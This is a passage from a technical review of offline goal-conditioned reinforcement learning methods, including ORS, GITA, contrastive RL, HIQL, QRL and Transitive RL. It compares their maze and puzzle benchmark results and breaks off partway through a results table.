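Their method, ORS, replaces the sparse reward with one that changes all along the route. A generative model first learns which states the recorded agent tends to visit after taking a given action. The reward is the negative of the average squared distance between those future states and the goal, estimated using a bound. GCIQL learns from this reward as usual. Venugopal and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the data and the environment, the best policy still takes the shortest route.

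Using straight-line distance from the current state to the goal as the reward made GCIQL perform worse than the sparse reward did. Measuring from future states instead helps because they follow the corridors. This could still mislead the agent in a dead end just across a wall from the goal, where its future states would also tend to be close to the goal.

GITA strengthens the signal differently, by using values for jumps of many lengths, all with the same discount factor. The next table lists its ant scores alongside those that Venugopal and colleagues report for ORS and several competing methods. Go-Fresh also shapes the reward, partly by measuring distances along a graph of recorded states.

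| Success rate (%) | Large, navigate | Giant, navigate | Large, explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL | 34 | 0 | 1 |
| GCIQL with multi-step targets | 53 | 1 | 0 |
| GCIQL with OTA's jumps | 90 | 26 | 0 |
| Go-Fresh | 88 | 30 | 38 |
| ORS | 88 | 56 | 22 |
| GITA | 91 | 78 | 72 |

The shaped reward raises GCIQL's score in the giant maze from 0 to 56% without any subgoals. Multi-step targets were very effective for the humanoid with 100 million steps, but they barely help here with one million. They fail completely on the explore data, as expected, because the recorded ant changes direction every ten steps and a multi-step target includes all that wandering. OTA scored zero on the explore data because its jumps were used with a single policy. With two policies, it scored 62% in Dutenhefner and colleagues' tests.

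ORS is very sensitive to the expectile. In the giant maze it scores 56% at 0.6, 15% at 0.75 and 1% at 0.9, so coming closer to a true maximum does not always give a better policy. Venugopal and colleagues suggest that a reward at every step gives such a rich signal that the method has less need for a high expectile.

ORS was not tested on stitch data, where every recording is short. Its model of future states learns by a recursion like TD learning, so it can in principle combine recordings that cross, but no score shows how well this works on such data.

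GITA's network needs the jump length as an input. When Dutenhefner and colleagues trained it on mixed lengths without that input, success with navigate data fell from 82% to 40% for the point in the giant maze and from 79% to 62% for the ant. Success in the giant humanoid maze was unaffected. At the largest distances they measured, the most useful length was 3 steps for the ant and 13 for the humanoid, which explains why a single fixed length needs tuning for each maze.

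Ten-step jumps with a discount factor of 0.99 produce nearly the same values as single steps with a factor of 0.999. But Dutenhefner and colleagues note that OTA's developers found that changing the discount factor alone did not reproduce the gains from longer jumps. This fits the lock experiment, where the one-step values still went wrong without any discounting.

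## Monte Carlo learning and network size in block-moving grids and mazes

Monte Carlo learning avoids the errors that build up over a chain of backups, but it has no explicit way to pass information from one recorded trajectory to another. Researchers have disputed for years how much this limitation matters when a neural network does the estimating. *TD or not TD* (2018) found that Monte Carlo training handled sparse and delayed rewards surprisingly well. In 2025, Bortkiewicz and colleagues argued that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between temporal-difference (TD) and Monte Carlo learning.

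### Contrastive reinforcement learning

The main MC method in this dispute is contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), from Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. It trains two encoders, which are networks that turn their input into a short list of numbers. One encodes a state and an action as φ(*s*, *a*), and the other encodes a goal as ψ(*g*). The score *f*(*s*, *a*, *g*) is the inner product of the two lists. Each round of training has four steps:

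1. Draw a state and its action from a recording.
2. Draw a later state from the same recording as a positive example, *g*⁺. A gap of *t* steps has a probability proportional to γ^*t*, so near states come up more often.
3. Draw a random state from the whole dataset as a negative example, *g*⁻.
4. Adjust both encoders to increase log σ(*f*(*s*, *a*, *g*⁺)) + log(1 − σ(*f*(*s*, *a*, *g*⁻))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns a score into a probability.

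The best possible score satisfies

e^*f*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) / *p*(*g*)

where *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) is how often *g* follows the state and action, counting later visits less, and *p*(*g*) is how often *g* comes up at random. A goal that follows three times as often as chance gets a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. The numerator is a behavioural value, because the positive examples come only from what the agent did in the data. The denominator is the same for every action, so it has no effect on which action scores best.

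The policy learns to choose high-scoring actions. Eysenbach and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training it this way on fixed data amounts to one approximate step of improvement over the recorded behaviour. An agent that keeps collecting new data with its improved policy can repeat the step.

Scoring on a logarithmic scale helps with distant goals. If the goal comes *d* steps later, the numerator is proportional to γ^*d*, so the score contains the term *d* ln γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step closer adds about 0.01 to the score at any distance, whereas the difference between ordinary values shrinks to almost nothing when the goal is far away. But the network rarely trains on distant goals. Even if the recordings never ended, only about one positive example in 23,000 would lie more than 1,000 steps ahead.

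In the crossing example, G never follows the step from S to J in any recording, so this combination appears in CRL's training only as a negative example. A network that fitted the data perfectly would give it the lowest possible score. A real network might score it higher, because the step from Y to J, which G does follow, leads to the same place. An encoder with limited capacity may well give both steps similar codes, which also raises the score for going from S towards G. Any stitching by CRL has to come from this kind of sharing, which works against part of the training signal. It is evidently unreliable in mazes, since on OGBench's short recordings CRL gets the ant to its goal in the medium maze about half the time and never gets the point to its goal.

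Eysenbach and colleagues suggested early on that network capacity might matter more than TD learning. When they used five critics (networks that estimate value) instead of two, CRL's scores on D4RL's two large ant mazes rose from 42 to 49 and from 49 to 54. Both new scores were higher than those of IQL, a TD method. This evidence is weak because the gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, and those mazes probably don't require stitching.

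### Carrying boxes on an open grid

Bortkiewicz and colleagues wanted a task in which they could check exactly which states an agent had met before. Their agent moves around a square grid without walls, picks up boxes and puts them down on target squares. Its six actions are moving in each of four directions, lifting and dropping. Because it lifts boxes instead of pushing them, it can never get one stuck in a corner. The grids are small, but eight boxes on a 5×5 grid have more than a million arrangements.

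The agent has no separate policy network. It picks actions at random, favouring those with higher estimated values, so a failure suggests a problem with the values rather than with a policy. Bortkiewicz and colleagues had each agent collect its own 500 million transitions and trained it with five random seeds. They tested CRL, along with TD and MC versions of both the Deep Q-Network (DQN) and C-learning, a classifier similar to CRL.

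The Quarters test uses a 6×6 grid divided into four quarters. In training, all the boxes start in one quarter and belong in an adjacent one. In the test, they belong in the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent could solve this with two moves of the kind it has practised, by taking all the boxes to an adjacent quarter and then to the goal.

As expected from the crossing example, DQN with TD learning was close to perfect in both training and testing with one box, while CRL and MC C-learning did far worse in testing than in training. But DQN got worse with every added box, and its test success fell to 0 with four.

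Few-to-Many, the other test, uses a 5×5 grid. In training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent has to move only the rest, but in the test it has to move them all. With three boxes, one of them in place during training, every method except MC DQN stitched well. TD DQN showed almost no drop in performance from training to test, and CRL and both versions of C-learning showed a small one. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute MC DQN's poor results mainly to poor exploration. CRL also managed to move four boxes after training in which it had to move only three. For all methods, the drop grew as more boxes started in place, and TD DQN held up best in the harder versions.

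### Leaving the familiar states

To explain why TD learning failed with four boxes, Bortkiewicz and colleagues distinguish closed tests from open ones. The agent can solve a closed test without leaving the states it met in training, while a sensible attempt at an open test is likely to lead outside them. Few-to-Many is closed because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, so every arrangement of boxes is familiar and only its pairing with the goal is new.

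The Quarters setting is open when there are several boxes. If an agent carries one box straight to the diagonal quarter and leaves the others behind, it creates an arrangement that never occurred in training, and its value estimates there may be useless. The researchers watched the agents and saw more of these failures as they added boxes.

A count of the arrangements shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that in training the agent puts boxes down only in the quarter where they started and the adjacent one where they belong:

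| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Familiar from training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 468 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,928 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 11,736 | 20% |

This explains DQN's decline, but not the MC methods' failure. With one box, every arrangement is familiar, yet CRL still had a large gap. MC methods therefore do not stitch reliably even within familiar states. Few-to-Many may be easier for the network. Moving any box to its target is progress wherever the other boxes are, so an agent that has learned to do this with two boxes has learned most of what it needs for three. A diagonal trip, however, requires the network to score a combination of start and goal unlike any it was trained on.

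The agents could also have practised the test by accident during training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues keep the agents' choices about as random as picking evenly among three of the six actions, so an agent will sometimes pick up a box that is already in place. Relabelling can turn that attempt into an example in which all the boxes move. Such accidents were also possible in Quarters, where the MC methods still did poorly, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing these examples from the training data would settle whether they matter.

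### Is size more important than TD learning?

The first critics had two layers of 256 units. Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced them with eight-layer critics with 1,024 units per layer, which have roughly a hundred times as many weights. Test success rose and the gap between training and test narrowed for both TD and MC methods. CRL, MC DQN and TD C-learning benefited most. A critic that obeys the triangle inequality, as QRL's distances do, did worse than CRL's, perhaps because distances on an open grid are always the same in both directions.

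They conclude that the difference between TD and MC learning is much smaller than the difference between small and large networks, but the experiment does not support so broad a claim. They compared sizes only in Few-to-Many, where most of the MC methods already stitched with the small critic and TD DQN had almost no gap left to close. They did not test whether a large critic would make CRL succeed in Quarters, where TD learning made the difference between failure and near-perfect success. The larger critics also had shortcuts between layers and a different activation function, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

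A 2026 version of the paper, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, makes the more modest claim that TD learning's advantage narrows as networks grow. The Few-to-Many results fit this claim.

### Up to a thousand layers in mazes with walls

The design of the larger critics came from Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, who trained much deeper CRL networks on simulated robots. Very deep networks are normally hard to train. Wang and colleagues used residual connections, which add the input of each block of four layers to its output, so that the training signal has a short way through the network. The agents start without any recordings and explore for themselves. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal:

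| Maze | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, U4-Maze | 11 | 286 |
| Ant, U5-Maze | 1 | 61 |
| Ant, Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, U-Maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often jumped at a particular network depth, such as 8 layers in the ant's Big Maze and 64 in the humanoid's U-Maze. In the U-Maze, performance kept rising up to 1,024 layers, but training took 134 hours instead of 3.

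The critic's values suggest that the extra layers help it account for walls. In the ant's U4-Maze, the agent must first walk away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even those on the wrong side of the wall, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. An open grid cannot expose the shallower critic's error, because straight-line distance is a good guide there.

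A higher score does not always mean better navigation, though. Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes humanoid agents with 256 or more layers that learned to catapult themselves over the U-Maze's wall instead of walking round it.

Wang and colleagues also tested stitching. They trained the ant in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. Those with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal. This is the most direct evidence that depth helps an MC method stitch in a maze with walls. But the agent again gathers its own data, which weakens the evidence. The 3-unit limit applies only to the tasks it receives, so an ant that wanders further can produce longer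 examples through relabelling.

### Why fixed recordings give a different answer

On OGBench's fixed datasets, Wang and colleagues found little benefit from deeper CRL networks. Increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered performance on two of three datasets and slightly raised it on the third, the stitch dataset for the ant in the medium maze. Ghugare and colleagues had also found that extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer on their split-region mazes.

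Imitation alone does not reconcile these failures with the successes. The Decision Transformer imitates, whereas CRL compares actions by their scores, but CRL also failed to improve on OGBench. With the new design, Wang and colleagues got better results from deeper goal-conditioned imitation on the medium stitch data, so architecture may explain part of the Decision Transformer result. Walls cannot be the main reason either, because depth helped CRL in mazes with walls when the agent explored for itself. The distinction between closed and open tests does not explain the failures either, because CRL did badly in OGBench's stitch mazes, which are essentially closed since the recordings cover the corridors.

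That leaves the data as the most likely explanation. Wang and colleagues tested its role by training three networks side by side. One collected all the data, while a deep and a shallow learner trained on it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored little. Depth therefore helps even a network that does not act, but only if the data covers enough. An exploring agent can also fill gaps by trying a route that its network rates highly, rightly or wrongly, and recording what happens. With fixed short recordings, the missing pairs stay missing, and a larger network may only become better at learning that S and G do not belong together.

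Another improvement to CRL shows the same split. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) gave the critic three consecutive actions instead of one, because a sequence reveals more about where the agent is heading. This nearly doubled average success on tasks where the agent explores. But on OGBench's explore data, success went from 5% to 4% in the medium ant maze and stayed at 0% in the large one.

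Researchers would need to train TD and MC critics of several sizes on the same fixed stitch data to separate the effect of network size from that of the learning rule. Wang and colleagues' results for agents that explore suggest that the two may interact, since standard TD methods gained nothing beyond 4 layers. TD C-learning, however, did benefit from a larger critic on the grid. C-learning and CRL both learn by classification, which may suit large networks better than fitting numerical values.

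### Shallower networks with a different loss

Later work has weakened the case for network depth itself. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) replaced CRL's loss with one that predicts when the agent will reach the goal. For each future step, the critic estimates the probability that the agent arrives at that step, given that it has not arrived earlier. A recording that ends before the agent reaches the goal counts only as evidence that the agent had not arrived by then.

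With 32 layers, this method spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal in every ant maze, two to four times as many as CRL did with up to 64 layers. The ant can cross any of these mazes in about 200 steps, so the mazes are short by OGBench's standards. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues made the Big Maze four times larger and trained on a billion transitions, CRL succeeded less than 30% of the time and the new method more than 80%. Both are MC methods, so the choice of loss can matter a great deal even without TD learning.

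*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) went further by training the distance between the two encoders' outputs to match the number of steps the agent took. In all four ant mazes, its 4-layer critic learned faster than CRL and the other baselines did at any depth up to 64 layers. In the Hardest Maze, the learned distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the agent still needed.

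When stitching from short recordings, this method has the drawback that it pushes goals from other trajectories at least about 1,000 steps away, even though some may be closer, as Bohlinger and Peters acknowledge. In the crossing example, it would push G away from S. The method also cannot measure times longer than its 1,000-step window, and Bohlinger and Peters write that longer tasks may benefit from bootstrapping or even strictly require it.

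## HIQL: one policy to choose subgoals and one to reach them

Bootstrapping can carry value from one recording to another, but over long distances the values are noisy. HIQL (Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning) leaves the noise in place and changes how the agent turns values into actions. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and a year later it had the best scores in most of OGBench's ant and humanoid mazes.

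### One value function, two policies

HIQL learns a single value function *V*(*s*, *g*) with the same one-step updates as GCIVL. It then trains two policies on the recordings by weighted imitation. The upper policy, πᴴ, proposes a subgoal. Its training example is the state *s*ₜ₊ₖ that the recorded agent reached *k* steps after *s*ₜ, and training increases the average of

exp(β[*V*(*s*ₜ₊ₖ, *g*) − *V*(*s*ₜ, *g*)]) log πᴴ(*s*ₜ₊ₖ | *s*ₜ, *g*)

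The difference in square brackets estimates how much progress the recorded agent made towards the goal in those *k* steps. The exponential turns this difference into a weight, so the policy mostly imitates stretches where the agent made good progress. The constant β controls how strongly the policy favours those stretches.

The lower policy, πᴸ, learns which action leads to the subgoal, and its objective has the same form:

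exp(β[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊ₖ) − *V*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊ₖ)]) log πᴸ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊ₖ)

The final goal does not appear here. The lower policy only ever deals with places a few dozen steps away.

At test time the upper policy proposes a new subgoal at every step, so the subgoal keeps moving ahead of the agent. Park and colleagues found that holding each subgoal for longer made little difference.

A complete state is hard to predict, especially if it is an image, so the upper policy outputs a code of ten numbers, which the lower policy takes as input. The code comes from a layer inside the value network that compresses the goal before the network estimates its value. Park and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, the code contains enough information to choose the best action if exact values can still be computed from it. In practice they compute the code from the current state as well as the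 goal. This loses the guarantee but works better, probably because an ant only needs to know where the subgoal is relative to itself. When the input is coordinates, the code makes little difference in D4RL's large mazes, where HIQL scores 88 and 86 with it and 87 and 81 without it.

Only the lower policy needs recorded actions. When Park and colleagues removed the actions from three-quarters of the recordings, the score on D4RL's large-diverse data stayed at about 88, but it fell from 53 to 38 in a maze twice the size.

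### Why a subgoal is easier to choose than an action

Suppose the agent on a line is 1,000 steps from its goal and its distance estimates are typically off by 3%, or 30 steps. A flat policy, meaning a single policy without subgoals, compares the states one step to either side, whose true distances to the goal are 999 and 1,001. The error in this comparison has a standard deviation of about 42 steps, much larger than the true difference of 2, so the agent goes the wrong way 48% of the time.

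The upper policy compares a state 25 steps ahead with one 25 steps behind. The error is still about 42 steps, but the difference is now 50 steps, so the policy chooses wrongly only 12% of the time. The lower policy again compares neighbouring states, but its goal is 25 steps away, so a 3% error is less than one step and the policy chooses wrongly 3% of the time.

For a goal *T* steps away and a proportional error σ, Park and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong step is at most

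Φ(−√2 / (σ√((*T*/*k*)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(*k*² + 1)))

The first term is the upper policy's error and the second is the lower policy's. The sum slightly overstates the total, because a wrong action towards a wrong subgoal happens to move the agent the right way. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact figure, which gives the last column here:

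| Subgoal distance *k* | Upper policy wrong | Lower policy wrong | Wrong step overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0% | 41% |
| 25 | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| 50 | 1% | 17% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 32% | 32% |

With this much noise, the best distance is close to the square root of *T*, about 32 steps. In Park and colleagues' experiments on ant mazes and robot-arm tasks, 25 to 50 steps generally worked best, and 5 or fewer did clearly worse. No fixed distance suits every goal. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead refines subgoals from coarse to fine, with an adaptive rule for when to stop.

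The table probably overstates HIQL's advantage, because it treats all errors as independent. In a real network, errors at neighbouring states are correlated, so they partly cancel out when a flat policy compares those states. Errors at states 50 steps apart are less correlated, so the upper policy benefits less from this cancellation.

The benefit also shrinks as the goal gets farther away. For a goal 3,000 steps away, with the same 3% error and subgoals 25 steps ahead, the agent goes the wrong way 36% of the time.

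### The tests of 2023

Park and colleagues tested the argument in Procgen Maze, a game in which the agent sees each maze as an image. They measured how often a policy chose the correct action when the goal was at least 50 steps away. In new mazes, a flat policy was right 48% of the time and HIQL 60%. A third method, which uses the next state as its subgoal, was right 47% of the time. That fits the formula, since a subgoal one step ahead does not reduce the upper policy's error. The evidence is moderate, because HIQL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs.

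Unlike the OGBench mazes, Procgen Maze also tests whether a policy can find a route through an unfamiliar layout. After training on 1,000 mazes, HIQL reached the goal in 78% of attempts in new mazes, compared with 60% for the flat policy. The gap was half as large on the training mazes, where HIQL succeeded in 87% of attempts and the flat policy in 78%.

The other maze results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. "Ultra" is a maze twice the size of D4RL's large one:

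| Method | Large-diverse | Large-play | Ultra-diverse | Ultra-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat imitation | 20 | 23 | 14 | 21 |
| Imitation with subgoals | 64 | 65 | 39 | 38 |
| Flat policy from learned values | 51 | 57 | 22 | 30 |
| HIQL | 88 | 86 | 53 | 39 |

The second row is hard to explain with the noise argument. Imitation with subgoals has no value function, and so no noisy values to compare, but it does far better than flat imitation. Some of that gap is due to tuning, since flat imitation later reached about 40 on both large datasets in OGBench's implementation, but a gap of more than 20 points remains.

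### Two specialists, or better examples?

In OGBench, Park and colleagues suspect instead that hierarchy helps mainly because each policy specialises in a simpler task and so generalises better at test time. They also ask whether a method without a hierarchy could get the same benefit.

Zhou and Kao ran an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They trained a flat policy on recorded actions, and used HIQL's upper policy only during training, to judge each action by its progress towards the upper policy's subgoals. The flat policy therefore had the clearer signal without splitting the work between two policies. In the large ant maze with navigate data, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for GCIVL and 90% for HIQL without the compressed code. The clearer signal thus accounts for about half of HIQL's advantage over GCIVL.

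Zhou and Kao attribute the rest to the training examples. HIQL's lower policy trains on subgoals that the recorded agent reached a few steps later, and the recorded action is usually a good way to get there. For a subgoal generated by a network, or a goal hundreds of steps away, the recorded action is more often a poor choice. This would also explain why imitation with subgoals does well, although it doesn't rule out that specialisation also contributes.

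Zhou and Kao's own method, SAW, gets the benefit with a single policy. It learns values as GCIVL does and trains a policy for nearby goals, much like HIQL's lower one. A second policy then learns to reach distant goals by matching the first policy's actions towards recorded subgoals, giving more weight to subgoals that raise the value. Only this second policy acts at test time, and nothing has to generate subgoals. They report that SAW matched or beat every method they compared it with across 20 datasets, and that no earlier method had achieved nontrivial success in the giant humanoid maze. An agent can therefore act without a hierarchy, though SAW still depends on a short-range policy during training. Multi-step SAC+BC reached 91% in the same maze with neither a hierarchy nor a short-range policy, but it needed 100 million recorded steps.

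### What the value function still has to do

Park and colleagues note in their billion-step study that HIQL shortens the policy's horizon but not the value function's, whose values still propagate back one step at a time. The subgoals do not join recordings either, because each one lies on the same recording as its starting state. In the crossing example, the upper policy learns to go from S to J when the goal is G only if TD learning has already produced a value function that ranks J above S for that goal.

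In the giant maze, HIQL fails when its values are not good enough. With the ant, its success rate falls from 65% on navigate data to 2% on stitch data. The lower policy is probably not the cause, because short runs are enough to learn how to reach a nearby subgoal, and HIQL succeeds 94% of the time in the medium maze with stitch data.

Discounting is a more likely cause, and the example of the line leaves it out. If the values are perfect, the discount factor is 0.99 and β is 1, as in HIQL's 2023 maze tests, then for a goal 1,000 steps away, a subgoal 25 steps closer gets a weight of only 1.001, compared with 1 for a subgoal that makes no progress. A discount factor of 0.995, OGBench's setting for the giant mazes, raises the weight to about 1.2. This far from the goal, the upper policy does little more than copy where the recorded agent went next. That works reasonably well when the recording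 continues to the goal. When the runs are short, the goal lies on another recording, and copying doesn't guide the agent toward it.

Results from other methods support this diagnosis. QRL has no subgoals, but its learned distances often guide the point through the giant maze with stitch data, where HIQL fails. In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute HIQL's failures to values that rank distant states in the wrong order. They found that OTA's longer jumps ordered states more consistently, and OTA scores well above HIQL in the giant mazes with stitch data.

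Simply raising the discount factor may not be enough. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how well GCIVL's values preserve the correct order of states. With ordinary networks, the accuracy of this ordering fell quickly as the discount factor rose, in some cases almost to chance. The paper's own network design kept the order mostly correct even with a discount factor close to 1.

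Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, shortens the chain of backups at the lower level by using a value network that evaluates a whole sequence of actions at once, so each backup covers several steps. Jawaid reports the best overall OGBench score among the methods compared, with the largest gains on long routes, such as in the giant humanoid maze. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the upper policy with a search through a graph of recorded states.

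### Better ways of proposing a subgoal

Other successors change the upper policy but not the value function. HIQL's upper policy outputs a single Gaussian, and *NFTR* (2026) points out that the noise argument never justified that choice. *NFTR* instead uses a normalising flow, which can represent several good subgoals at once.

Hierarchical implicit flow Q-learning (HIFQL), which Dong and colleagues published in April 2026, makes a similar change to both policies. They compared it with their own runs of HIQL:

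| Maze | HIQL | HIFQL |
|---|---|---|
| Point, large, navigate | 55.9 | 80.5 |
| Point, giant, navigate | 54.7 | 74.4 |
| Point, large, stitch | 14.3 | 25.4 |
| Ant, large, navigate | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Ant, giant, navigate | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| Humanoid, large, navigate | 48.6 | 28.8 |
| Ant with images, large, navigate | 52.9 | 74.8 |
| Ant with images, giant, navigate | 3.5 | 30.2 |

HIFQL improves results for the point robot and, with images, for the ant. The gains with images also reflect its better-organised subgoal codes. But it does worse than HIQL with both robots when they receive coordinates, and on the point robot's large stitch data it scores far below QRL's 76.7. Dong and colleagues did not test it on giant stitch data.

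They suggest that a more flexible policy matters less when walking is the hard part. That could explain why success doesn't improve, but not why it drops from 89% to 37% in the medium humanoid maze. The drop may be due to randomness, because HIFQL generates every subgoal and action from fresh random noise, whereas HIQL acts without randomness in OGBench's maze tests. Random variation could easily unbalance a humanoid, but it could also free a point that is stuck against a wall. If it does free the point, some of the point's improvement comes from randomness rather than from representing several routes.

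Zhang and colleagues remove values from the upper level entirely. Their method, DSP, trains a generative model to predict the state *k* steps ahead, with and without the goal as an input. At test time it amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which pushes the subgoal towards the goal. On the line, DSP beats HIQL whenever it proposes the wrong direction less often than noisy values would, which is 12% of the time in the example above. Zhang and colleagues note that nothing guarantees this for very distant goals or thinly covered mazes.

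They report better results than earlier methods on a range of tasks, especially in mazes that need several subgoals. In the giant ant maze with navigate data, DSP's subgoals follow the corridors, while HIQL's sometimes get stuck or land in walls. However, those recordings are long enough to contain a whole route. With short recordings, an upper policy that doesn't use a value function has no explicit way to learn that a subgoal on one recording leads to a goal on another.

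## Transitive RL: building long estimates from two shorter ones

HIQL uses a subgoal to split up the choice of actions, but it still learns its values one step at a time. A subgoal can split the value estimate too. The shortest route from a state *s* to a goal *g* can't be longer than the shortest route that goes through some third state *w*:

*d*(*s*, *g*) ≤ *d*(*s*, *w*) + *d*(*w*, *g*)

This is the triangle inequality. Because the value is γ^*d*, adding distances amounts to multiplying values:

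*V*(*s*, *g*) ≥ *V*(*s*, *w*) × *V*(*w*, *g*)

The two sides are equal when *w* lies on a shortest route. In the crossing example, the values from S to J and from J to G are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is the correct value from S to G. QRL builds the inequality into the network, while Transitive RL (TRL) uses it as an update rule.

### Pulling states apart

In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) use a network whose distances satisfy the triangle inequality for any three states, whatever its weights. Such a distance, called a quasimetric, can differ by direction, as when a car takes longer to climb a hill than to roll down it. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal distances in any goal-reaching problem form a quasimetric, so the restriction never excludes the correct distances.

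QRL, short for quasimetric reinforcement learning, trains this network to make the average distance between random pairs of states as large as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step at 1 or less. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut, when the gap equals that chain's length. In the crossing example, the distances from S to J and from J to G can be at most 1, so the distance from S to G can be at most 2, and training pushes it up to exactly 2. QRL therefore needs no series of backups to join recordings that share a state. It also needs no discount factor, so each step counts as 1 however far away the goal is.

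Wang and colleagues prove that this recovers the optimal distances if actions always have the same result, the data covers enough pairs and the network can represent any quasimetric. They tested it on a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, where the state is just the car's position and speed. Among the methods they compared, only QRL recovered the true distances accurately. Ordinary Q-learning, a TD method, improved when they gave it a quasimetric network but still missed fine details. They attribute such limited gains to TD learning passing through intermediate estimates that are not quasimetrics.

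### Doubling the distance instead of adding a step

TRL, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from a rule for updating *V*(*s*, *g*), the value of state *s* for goal *g*. The value is 1 if the agent is already at the goal and γ if a single action takes it there. For every other pair of state and goal, the new value is the largest product *V*(*s*, *w*) × *V*(*w*, *g*) over all subgoals *w*.

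One round of this rule gives correct values for all pairs up to two steps apart. Each further round doubles that distance, so 12 rounds cover 4,096 steps. To cover 3,000 steps, one-step backups need about 3,000 rounds and 50-step backups need 60. With this rule, a route ten times as long needs only three or four more rounds.

Even with fewer rounds, an estimate for 3,000 steps still depends on 2,999 joins, each of which can add an error. Suppose again that every fitted value misses its target by ε in the same direction. With a discount factor of 0.999 and every split in the middle, the error at 3,000 steps is about 150ε, compared with 950ε for one-step backups. The error is therefore about 6 times smaller, while the number of rounds is 250 times smaller, falling from 3,000 to 12. More than nine-tenths of the 150ε comes from segments shorter than 25 steps, because there are so many of them.

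### Why the best subgoal is usually a mistake

An algorithm can safely take the maximum over all subgoals when it has a table of exact values, but with a neural network, the largest product is usually one that the network has overestimated. Suppose a goal is 3,000 steps away, with a true value of 0.05, and 1,000 subgoals are equally good. If each product has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest will be about 0.08, which makes the route look 500 steps shorter than it is. Longer estimates that use this one will include its error.

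Thin walls make this worse, because taking the maximum will select a false shortcut through the wall for every journey from one side to the other.

TRL avoids the problem with three devices. It takes subgoals only from the trajectory that contains the start and the goal. It replaces the maximum with expectile regression, as GCIQL does for actions. It can also give short segments more weight, because the long estimates depend on them. For positions *i* < *j* on a trajectory and a subgoal at position *k* between them, the loss is

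ρ × *D*(*Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ), *Q̄*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *s*ₖ) × *Q̄*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ, *s*ⱼ))

Here *Q̄* is a slowly updated copy of the value network *Q*. *D* measures the mismatch between the estimate and the product, with an expectile of 0.7. The factor ρ is 1/(1 + estimated distance)^λ, so a λ of 0 switches off the extra weight on short segments. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a trajectory and two positions on it, *i* and *j*. The later state serves as the goal.
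2. Draw a subgoal position *k* at random from *i* to *j* − 1.
3. Multiply the two shorter estimates. For a segment of zero or one step, use the exact value, 1 or γ.
4. Move the long estimate towards the product.
5. Train the policy to choose actions with high values without straying far from the recorded ones.

When the subgoal is the next state, the product is the usual one-step TD target, so TRL includes one-step backups as a special case. Random splits are only slightly less efficient than splits in the middle. Park and colleagues show that the longer part contains at most three-quarters of the steps on average, so if one follows the longer part at each split, breaking a 3,000-step segment down into single steps takes at most about 28 splits on average.

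TRL is also closer to Monte Carlo learning than its update rule suggests. When a trajectory's states occur nowhere else in the data, each step has the value γ, so however TRL splits a segment of *n* steps, the product is γ^*n*, which is the Monte Carlo target. TRL can do better only where the network shares values between similar states. If another trajectory covers part of the same route faster, the expectile pulls the shared estimate for that part towards the faster time, which also improves the estimate for every longer segment that includes it.

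### A tie in the giant maze

Park and colleagues tested TRL on three of the tasks from the billion-step study: the giant humanoid maze and the puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons. They compared it with one-step TD learning and with a plain Monte Carlo method that fits γ^*n* directly. All three methods used the same settings, except that the researchers tuned the strength of the pull towards recorded actions separately for each method and task. The other rows of the table are for reference. TDP takes a maximum over randomly drawn subgoals, and COE trains an extra network to propose them.

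| Success rate (%) | Giant humanoid maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 79 | 97 | 51 |
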